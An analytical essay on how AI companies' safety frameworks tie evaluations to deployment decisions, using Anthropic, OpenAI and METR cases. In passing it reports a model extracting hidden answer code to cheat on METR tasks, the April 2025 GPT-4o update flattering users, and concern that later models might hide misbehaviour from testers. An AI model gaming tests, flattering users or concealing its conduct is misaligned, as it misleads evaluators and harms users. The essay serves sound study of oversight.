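Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement about risk and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to hold it to account, hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

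Anthropic's deadlines are mostly for documents. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. The policy sets no comparable deadline for the safeguards themselves. Under its recommendations to industry, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. This would work as a default if Anthropic had bound itself to it, but the company writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone.

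Imprecise evidence led to a dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed the research threshold, even though the threshold was an exact number. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the dispute through company filings and reviews by METR. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

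An exact threshold helped here because METR could compare 1.97 with 2 and say how close the result was. Nobody could do that for the biological threshold. But the final determination depended on forecasts, some of which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

The action that follows is a list of plans, including ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems, systematic alignment tests, and progress reports reviewed by at least one independent party. None of these by itself stops a release or a training run. When Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". A complete rule would have settled most of those implications in advance.

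Karnofsky's paper shows how differently three companies could write rules for similar dangers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their documents since, so the comparison below sets their 2024 texts beside Anthropic's version of July 2026:

| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Described abilities or uses, one with a number | "High" and "critical" levels in four risk categories | "Critical Capability Levels" |
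| Action for each threshold | Company plans | Limits on deployment and development | Chosen case by case from a list |
| If safeguards are not ready | Delay required only in certain competitive situations, otherwise optional | No deployment above "medium", no further development above "high" | Pause, or add protocols such as more precise warning tests |

OpenAI's 2024 text came closest to a rule that a reader could apply without asking the company. However, its limits applied to the score after mitigation, so someone at OpenAI had to judge how much the safeguards had reduced the risk. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI's leadership rules on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the people involved largely decide what action to take. Google DeepMind's 2024 text was less specific. The company planned to match particular mitigations to particular levels in a later version, so a reader who knew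 that a model had reached a level still wouldn't know what the company would do.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for frontier reinforcement-learning runs would require a safety case for a run to continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The requirement sets a clear default, because a developer without that argument can't continue the run. It also applies during training, when a model may already be in a position to do harm even though no launch is near.

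It leaves open how good the argument has to be. Anthropic's "affirmative case" has the same problem. A skilled writer can fit almost any single test result into a long argument, using a low score as support and explaining a high one away. Developers could guard against this by listing, before the tests, the results that would defeat the argument. For the cyber model in the table, the developer might state in its safety case that five captured networks would refute any claim that the model is too weak to do harm, and that the case would then have to rest on safeguards instead.

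### When the author of the rule rewrites it

All of these rules are voluntary, in that the company bound by a rule can also change it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next rule would be ready before the next kind of model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the same day that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4.

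An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that the new policy did not describe any in detail.

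Anthropic's changelog largely supports Obsolete's account of what changed. In the revision of 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels, so the commitment added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

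Obsolete's word "quietly" is harder to judge. The main list of versions did not flag the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it, as Obsolete acknowledged in a correction. On its updates page, Anthropic (2026) describes the March 2025 revision as minor and mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

Anthropic also denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure is real, but everyone in it belongs to Anthropic or to a body that Anthropic created. The release did not break the rule then in force, because Anthropic had already dropped the promise, but it did so shortly before the promise would have required something. A commitment to do work by a certain point is worth very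 little if the company can withdraw it as that point approaches.

Even closer to the release, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to it. The argument may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic had no model that needed to meet the standard.

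Legislation would prevent a company from rewriting the decision rule itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessment and testing for all frontier developers, including Anthropic.

### Rules written in ignorance

The main objection to fixing decision rules early is that the people writing them know too little. They may choose the wrong capability, or choose the right one but a test that turns out not to measure it, and then the company must act on a trigger that no longer makes sense.

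Some of the rules Anthropic set in its 2023 policy proved unsuitable or hard to apply. The policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the dangers. By October 2024 it believed that this ability, at the level first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 protections, and it made the trigger a prompt for further testing instead. The policy also required a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that teams were sacrificing quality to keep up that pace. One round finished three days late because the testers were still improving their methods. Evaluators also could not confidently estimate the safety margin the policy required, which was measured in computing power.

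Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, so its account deserves some caution. Still, the failures it describes are specific and look believable, and they all concern the threshold or the evidence. A company that knows little about how dangerous models will develop can still say who will decide, by when, and what happens if the test breaks down.

The best reply on the threshold and the evidence is that a company can revise the rule openly before the test. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a company doesn't have to keep a rule just because it seemed sensible in 2023. Revision can also make a rule stricter. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and moved the start of training from November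 to January. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the change.

Developers test continually and learn about a model while they are still training it, so it can be unclear whether a decision rule was fixed before the test. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that it would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic published the change with its reasons, but only a week before the date by which METR thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold. The revision may have been a sincere clarification, and Anthropic declared the revised threshold met in November. Still, an outsider can't rule out that the early figures affected the wording.

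A company could freeze its decision rule for each model on a stated date, such as the day testers first receive a version of the model. Later changes would apply only to the next model. The company could then use what it learns from one model to improve the rule for the next, without changing how it judges the current one.

Some rules fixed before the test will still be wrong. In the worked example, the developer with a prior of 1% lost only 0.43 by having to add safeguards, while the one with a prior of 50% lost 2.5 by having to drop them, slightly more than the 2.35 lost by arguing away half the flags. So a company should be free to add protection that the rule doesn't require, as Anthropic's policy already allows, but should have to go through the departure procedure to remove required protection.

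Some capabilities arrived before anyone had written a rule about them. One proposal for these cases is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers ask what they would have promised a few years earlier and keep that promise now. Someone told in 2020 that a model would score nearly three times as high as human experts on a difficult virology exam might well have asked for strong safeguards before its release. Developers would act on that earlier judgement instead of getting used to each new score.

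After a test, nobody can be sure what threshold they would have committed to beforehand, and they already know which models it would affect. The early safety frameworks are a better guide than memory because they are dated and on record, but they can be mistaken, as Anthropic's self-copying trigger apparently was. It is therefore reasonable to require a developer that wants to change an old threshold to explain what it has since learned that makes the threshold wrong, other than that a model has now crossed it.

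## When the result is inconclusive

A decision rule can fail even when everyone follows it, because the result may not show which side of the threshold the model is on. In the hypothetical rule about breaking into company networks, a score of 3 or 4 out of 20 is inconclusive. The developer then follows the default, as it would have done without a valid test.

The test may still have been worth running, because a score of 2 would have let the developer release as planned. But if the developer was already sure that the model would take over at least three networks, no possible score could have changed the default decision, so the test had no value for that decision.

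### Which results can overturn a default

A developer with a precautionary default adds safeguards unless someone shows that the model is safe enough, while a developer with a permissive default releases the model as planned unless someone shows that it is dangerous.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic divides evaluations along similar lines. A poor score on a "rule-out" evaluation shows that a model is below a threshold. A "rule-in" evaluation sets a higher bar and is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in evaluations are much harder to run, since they typically compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Which kind is useful depends on the default:

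| Default | Rule-out test | Rule-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | A poor score lets the developer leave the safeguards out | No result changes the decision |
| Permissive | No result changes the decision | A high score leads the developer to add safeguards |

A trial can do both jobs if it is large and precise enough to show that a model gives people very little help. Most tests can do only one, so a developer can easily spend money on a good test of the wrong kind.

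The better default depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous after an unclear result. In the worked example, adding safeguards becomes the better choice above 12.5%. If dangerous and safe models are equally likely to produce an unclear result, that result does not change the developer's probability of danger. A developer at 10% should then release as planned, and one at 15% should add safeguards. Each would lose 2 by following the opposite default.

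That loss can cancel out the benefit of testing. At a prior of 10%, the example's test is worth 4.7 if it always gives a clear answer. If it is unclear seven times in ten, the clear answers are worth about 1.4 on average, and a precautionary default would lose the same amount by adding safeguards after every unclear result.

The usual argument for the precautionary default is that the harm could be enormous. If a dangerous model did ten times as much damage in the example, both with and without safeguards, the switch point would fall from 12.5% to about 1.4%. Very few unclear results would leave a developer confident enough to put the probability that the model is dangerous below that.

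### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said its own thresholds had become hard to apply. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

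The quick tests were rule-out tests, so they were useful only while models failed them. Once a developer can predict that every new model will pass, it learns nothing from running them.

Anthropic responded to the ambiguity by adding the relevant safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Most of the people it wanted to persuade followed the permissive default, not the precautionary one that Anthropic was following. A company can accept a burden because it suspects a danger, but a legislature or a competitor asked to accept the same burden will usually want to see that the danger exists.

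This account warrants some caution because Anthropic gave the ambiguity as one of three reasons for restructuring its commitments, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and higher-level requirements that it could hardly meet alone. Developers are also much more likely to respond to an inconclusive result with precautions when those precautions cost less. Anthropic reported that the safeguards it had already adopted came at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not hold at higher levels.

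### ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having determined that the model needed them. The model would have needed them if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon of mass destruction.

The most direct test was a planning trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group scored 25% on average, against 63% with Opus 4 and 42% with the smaller Sonnet 4. Anthropic calls the ratio between such scores "uplift". Some of its results were as follows:

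| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the threshold in the planning trial. It scored above the upper threshold on one virology task and between the two thresholds on the other. It fell well short of the threshold on the knowledge questions, whose grading Anthropic thought was unreliable. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model and found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of making a weapon, but also that it made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

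The planning trial was also imprecise. Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that margin describes the uncertainty in the average, it alone would allow an uplift from about 1.7 to 5.3, a range that includes both thresholds. Even a precise figure would not have shown how well a written plan translates into laboratory work, and Anthropic acknowledged it didn't know how much hands-on skill matters.

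Anthropic fitted Opus 4 with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, searched the model's traffic for attacks that got through, paid outsiders to find ways around the protections, and let some vetted users apply for exemptions. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The protections blocked some harmless requests and required a moderate amount of extra computing.

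Probably no result would have changed how Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic wanted to be ready early and to start learning how to run the protections. The system card instead attributes the decision to the Opus 4 results, which did not let Anthropic rule the danger out. Both accounts can be true, but if the company had already decided, a low score would probably have left the protections in place.

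The tests did affect the decision about Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the older and weaker ASL-2 standard. Even there, Anthropic did not apply the burden of proof strictly. Sonnet 4 scored between the thresholds on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation, and the company had to decide using other evidence, such as the planning trial.

The Opus 4 results could have mattered in two other ways. Anthropic had to rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections, and failing to do so would have changed the requirements for launch. Its announcement also left open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed the model didn't need them. By the next version, Claude Opus 4.1, the biology section of the system card began with the ASL-4 tests. That order makes sense because ASL-4 was the threshold at which a result could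 still change a decision.

### The "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks with software tools. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but would treat the launch as High anyway.

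The scores were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all beat the average human score of 40%. It did better than earlier models at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions but scored below the median expert's 42%. On ten very hard questions from SecureBio that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

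While SecureBio was running two of its private exams, a fault in the product caused the agent to stop working through long chains of searches and begin answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's, and anyone reassured by that drop would have been misled. The agent could also look up answers online, which could raise its scores without any improvement in reasoning.

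Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that would not refuse their requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The threshold concerned what a novice could do in a laboratory, which these sessions did not measure.

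OpenAI gave the High rating because its models had been improving in small steps. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI believed that several minor gains could push a model over the threshold without any single test showing it. It trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, ran two layers of automated monitoring on all of the agent's traffic, and set up a process for banning users who sought help with weapons. A staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release the model without comprehensive mitigations.

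Different scores might have changed the rating, but probably not much else. A month before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It had also put early versions of the same protections on o3, which it rated below High. Because OpenAI treats its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, a low score would have been weak grounds for a lower rating. OpenAI later repeated the precautionary wording for gpt-5-thinking, one of its GPT-5 models.

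*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commended OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. That judgement of the launch seems right, but the rating is then less informative to outsiders, who cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold or its developer just could not rule that out.

### A trial with an answer on both sides

The obvious remedy is to measure what novices can do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public attempt. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions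 over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials or methods to use.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

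After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI access might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

A developer with a permissive default would leave the safeguards out because this result doesn't prove danger, while one with a precautionary default would keep them because a doubling remains possible, so both would do what they would have done before the trial.

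Whether the interval is too wide depends on the threshold. If a committee had decided beforehand to act at an uplift of 5, the trial would have given it a clear answer. With a threshold of 1.5, it would have learned very little. Anthropic's thresholds of 2.8 and 5 don't transfer directly, because they concern the whole process of acquiring a weapon and the estimate concerns one laboratory task. Hong and colleagues note that experts don't agree on how much uplift is meaningful, so even with a narrower interval, people might have disagreed about the threshold and left the question about the model unsettled.

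Narrowing the interval would also take many more participants. As a rough rule, halving an interval takes four times as many, which here means about 600. Even then, the interval would shrink by less than half, because some of the uncertainty comes from differences between the tasks. An easier improvement is to record partial progress. People with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and the estimated probability that the models helped ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. That is better evidence of some effect, though it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter.

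The results also came too late to inform the launch of either Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. The trial began about a month after the release of Opus 4 and ended in August 2025. The results appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic complained the same month that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Three figures for one model

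A measurement can also be inconclusive because nobody can agree what to count. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

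| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest would put it far beyond anything METR had measured. A decision rule with a 40-hour threshold would lead to opposite decisions depending on the scoring.

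More attempts at the same tasks would not make the result conclusive. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The right choice depends on the danger in question. Someone worried about automated research wants to know what the model can solve honestly, whereas someone worried about models breaking out of their restrictions should probably treat the cheating as a relevant skill. The test also had too few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

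METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had mainly set out to measure the time horizon, but that measurement contributed almost nothing to its conclusion.

METR was also unsure how to interpret the misbehaviour. The model cheated openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean alignment result can therefore be as inconclusive as a bad one. METR thought that determining whether such a model behaved better or only hid its misbehaviour would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-deployment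 tests don't provide.

### A harder test or no test

When a result leaves a developer between the thresholds, the developer can run a harder and slower test, or skip the test and apply the safeguard. Skipping the test is reasonable when the safeguard imposes little burden and danger is fairly likely, which in the worked example meant a prior probability above 39%. Applying the safeguard early also gives the company practice, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so with Opus 4.

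The argument for a harder test is that safeguards can be burdensome. OpenAI withholds detailed laboratory help from the general public, including some people doing useful biology. The burden rises steeply at higher levels of protection. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". No company will adopt such measures just because it failed to rule out a risk, and a company would need very good evidence to persuade a government to help.

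The developer can also release with safeguards and test afterwards, but the result is then useful only for the rest of the model's life. At a prior of 25%, a perfect test would save the developer in the example 7.5 by letting it drop unnecessary safeguards. If the cost of the safeguards is spread evenly over the model's life and the result arrives halfway through, the saving is 3.75, and it falls to zero if the developer has already replaced the model.

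A late result can still inform decisions about newer models, but mostly if it reveals a danger. Proof that an old model gave novices substantial help would be a strong reason to expect the same from a more capable successor without safeguards, but if the old model gave little help, the successor might still give more. Slow trials are therefore a poor way for a company to establish that its next model is safe to launch. They are better suited to persuading governments and other companies that a danger is real, a purpose for which Anthropic found its evidence too weak.

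## Evaluations with no action attached

An accurate test with a clear result can still go unused because nobody has connected it to a decision. Under the calculation, such a test has zero value to the developer. This can happen when a company publishes a score without a threshold, describes a result too vaguely to use, or receives the result after the release. It can also happen when the result comes from an outsider who can only advise, or when no engineers are free to fix what the test found.

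### Scores without a threshold

In early 2025, OpenAI would hold back a ChatGPT update if the model failed certain safety evaluations, most of which covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested for deception and for hallucination, in which a model states invented facts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had used these two kinds of test more to track overall progress than to block a launch. OpenAI gave no score on either at which it would have held back an update.

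The right action can depend entirely on the missing threshold. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) gave four released models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could help a weapon-maker. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right. The researchers also gave the models 39 openly dangerous chemistry requests. GPT-4o helped with about half, compared with 10 to 15% for the other three. If a company considered 60% on the multiple-choice questions too high, GPT-4o would have needed stronger safeguards before release. If the company accepted scores up to 80%, GPT-4o would have been fit to release, and its weak refusals would have mattered mainly for more capable future models. Bowen and colleagues chose both thresholds only as illustrations.

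### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described its review process because of a release that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI saw this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

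The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including most of those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure approval partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new version had been trained to earn. A sycophantic model was at least as likely to pass as a good one, so passing was very weak evidence that the model was fine.

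Experienced staff at OpenAI also spend time talking to each new model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured it, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

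The company then had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and a week later it said this had been the wrong decision.

OpenAI runs its vibe checks to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The checks can therefore change a decision only when they conflict with the metrics. If OpenAI always follows the metrics in those cases, the checks are worthless, however perceptive the testers are.

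In OpenAI's defence, the comment "slightly off" gave it little information. Testers may say it about many harmless updates, and OpenAI did not report how often they do. But besides launching or cancelling, the company could have spent a few days finding out what was bothering them.

OpenAI did act quickly once the model was in use. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about a day.

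OpenAI then changed its launch rule so that someone has to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality can each be a reason to block one. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to try some models on volunteers first.

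The new rule attaches an action to the testers' view but still has no threshold, because OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object or how strongly. Behaviour may now count for more, since one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was the way it described its work to users.

### Results too vague to act on

Bowen and colleagues want companies to report tests of a model both with and without its safeguards, because the right action depends on the combination:

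| | The protected model refuses dangerous requests | The protected model helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but later models need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Restricted release through the developer's own servers, with strong protection for the weights | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

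Most of the company reports surveyed in early 2025 gave only half of the information the table needs, and some gave less. Meta published a single sentence about its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, stating that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". It did not say whether it had tested the model with or without safeguards.

That omission affected the most important decision, which was to publish the weights of Llama 3.1 and so let users train the safeguards away. If Meta tested the model only with the safeguards in place, its finding is very weak evidence of what a determined person could do with the published weights.

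Google reported that Gemini 1.5 refused more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rates, and it listed no tests of the model without safeguards. At the time, Google let customers fine-tune the model (train it further) on any data they liked, which Bowen and colleagues thought made the safeguards trivial to remove.

Companies sometimes have good reason to leave out detail, since a full account of a weapons test could help someone who wants to do harm. Bowen and colleagues suggest that a company could at least publish whether the model crossed a stated threshold and give the details to a government institute in confidence. Knowing whether the model crossed the threshold can be more useful than knowing its exact score if readers also know what the company will do in each case.

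Reports have become much longer since then, but the problem remains. Reuel and colleagues found in 2026 that 96.5% of the published results they checked lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the test.

### Results that arrive late or from outside

The laboratory trial with 153 novices is an example of a test finished after release, since it began only after Claude Opus 4 launched. A company's results can also reach other people late. Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter version of their argument, that OpenAI rated o3, the model behind its Deep Research tool, as "medium" risk and promised to publish the evaluations later. OpenAI may well have had the results in time for its own decision, but customers could not check the rating before using the tool.

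Outside testers face a different difficulty, because they have to persuade someone else even when their results are timely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the procedure in Anthropic's policy at that time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, as they do under the current version. Before acting on it, they had to send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with any outside feedback. The board therefore saw an outsider's objections before the company acted, but after the executives had decided.

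Outside evaluators have often had too little access to reach decisive conclusions. In early 2025, according to Bowen and colleagues, independent evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, through the kind of interface customers use. If a model refuses a request under those conditions, the tester can't tell whether it could have helped. Access has since improved, and SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological classifiers off.

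Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, adds that evaluators know they have little say over releases and so rarely recommend for or against one. They hand over the results and the launch goes ahead. Advice works best when it comes with an obvious action, as it did when SecureBio found a weakness in an early version of the same model.

### Findings that wait for engineers

Zhang and Esposito also have a field record of evaluation findings and repairs from Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. The failures are frozen screens and dropped calls, which are very different from weapons and cyberattacks, but the record shows the findings and repairs on a single timeline.

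Between late March and late August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 interviews in 14 batches. They scored each interview on nine groups of features, such as delays and interruptions, and flagged any critical failure. During the same period, the firm made three changes to the version that applicants used, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July.

The estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% at the start to a peak of 6.3% in early May, a few weeks after the April change. Zhang and Esposito interpret this as a problem that had been found but not yet fixed, and they think engineers' time was probably scarcer than information.

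But the failure rate began to fall about two months before the next recorded change, so the July repairs can't have started the improvement. Zhang and Esposito suggest other reasons the rate might change between releases: someone may have changed a setting outside the code records, the vendor may have updated the underlying model without notice, or the mix of applicants may have shifted.

They acknowledge several limits of the record. The code history shows how active the engineers were, but not how much more they could have done or how many findings were waiting to be addressed. A firm that saves its repairs for a few large releases would have the same code history as one short of engineers. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding. The firm also evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no comparison to show what the evaluations achieved.

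Zhang and Esposito also checked whether code changes tended to follow findings. Of 27 groups of changes, 63% came within seven days of a date on which reviewers signed off scores, compared with 67% expected by chance. When they simulated a firm in which every change responded to a finding, the check detected the link only 37% of the time, so this result is not evidence that the engineers ignored the findings.

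One episode looks more encouraging. In May and June, reviewers' overall impression of a pre-release version fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the detailed checklist scores barely moved. The engineers withdrew one of their changes, and the problem never reached applicants. As with OpenAI's testers, the reviewers' general impression reflected something that the formal measures missed. But nobody recorded whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own testing led to the withdrawal.

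A finding can also go out of date before anyone acts on it. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed by as much as it did around the April release. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks. The firm's longest gap between releases was almost 14 weeks, so by July some of the spring findings may no longer have described the agent accurately.

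### Value to other people and later decisions

The discussion so far covers only the developer's immediate decision. A result that doesn't change the current launch may still be useful to others, or to the same company later.

*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for product testing in general, arguing that not every evaluation has to determine whether a model should launch. The group that wrote it includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix. A test of one debugging task can show developers how to improve a coding agent, but whether a weakness it finds should delay the launch depends on how often users would meet it and how much damage it would do. Netflix runs some experiments only to learn from them and will not launch the tested change whatever the result.

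Safety tests can have the same kind of use. Even if a model isn't capable enough for its answers to do harm, Bowen and colleagues would test whether it refuses dangerous requests. The result makes little difference to that model's release, but the company learns whether its safeguards are good enough for a dangerous successor. This seems right, provided the next model has similar safeguards and there is still time to improve them.

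Regulators are another audience for evaluation results. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the European AI Office, argue that a regulator can fairly demand a particular test only if it is informative about the risk, no equally informative test is less burdensome, and the burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained. They count intrusion into the company's business as part of the burden, along with money and computing time.

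They suggest starting with cheap tests. A regulator who wants to learn whether a model could find and exploit unknown software flaws might begin with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the sections of code where testers have planted flaws. This is a rule-out test, so testing can stop if the model fails. If it succeeds, the regulator can ask for BountyBench or CyberGym, which are more realistic and more expensive.

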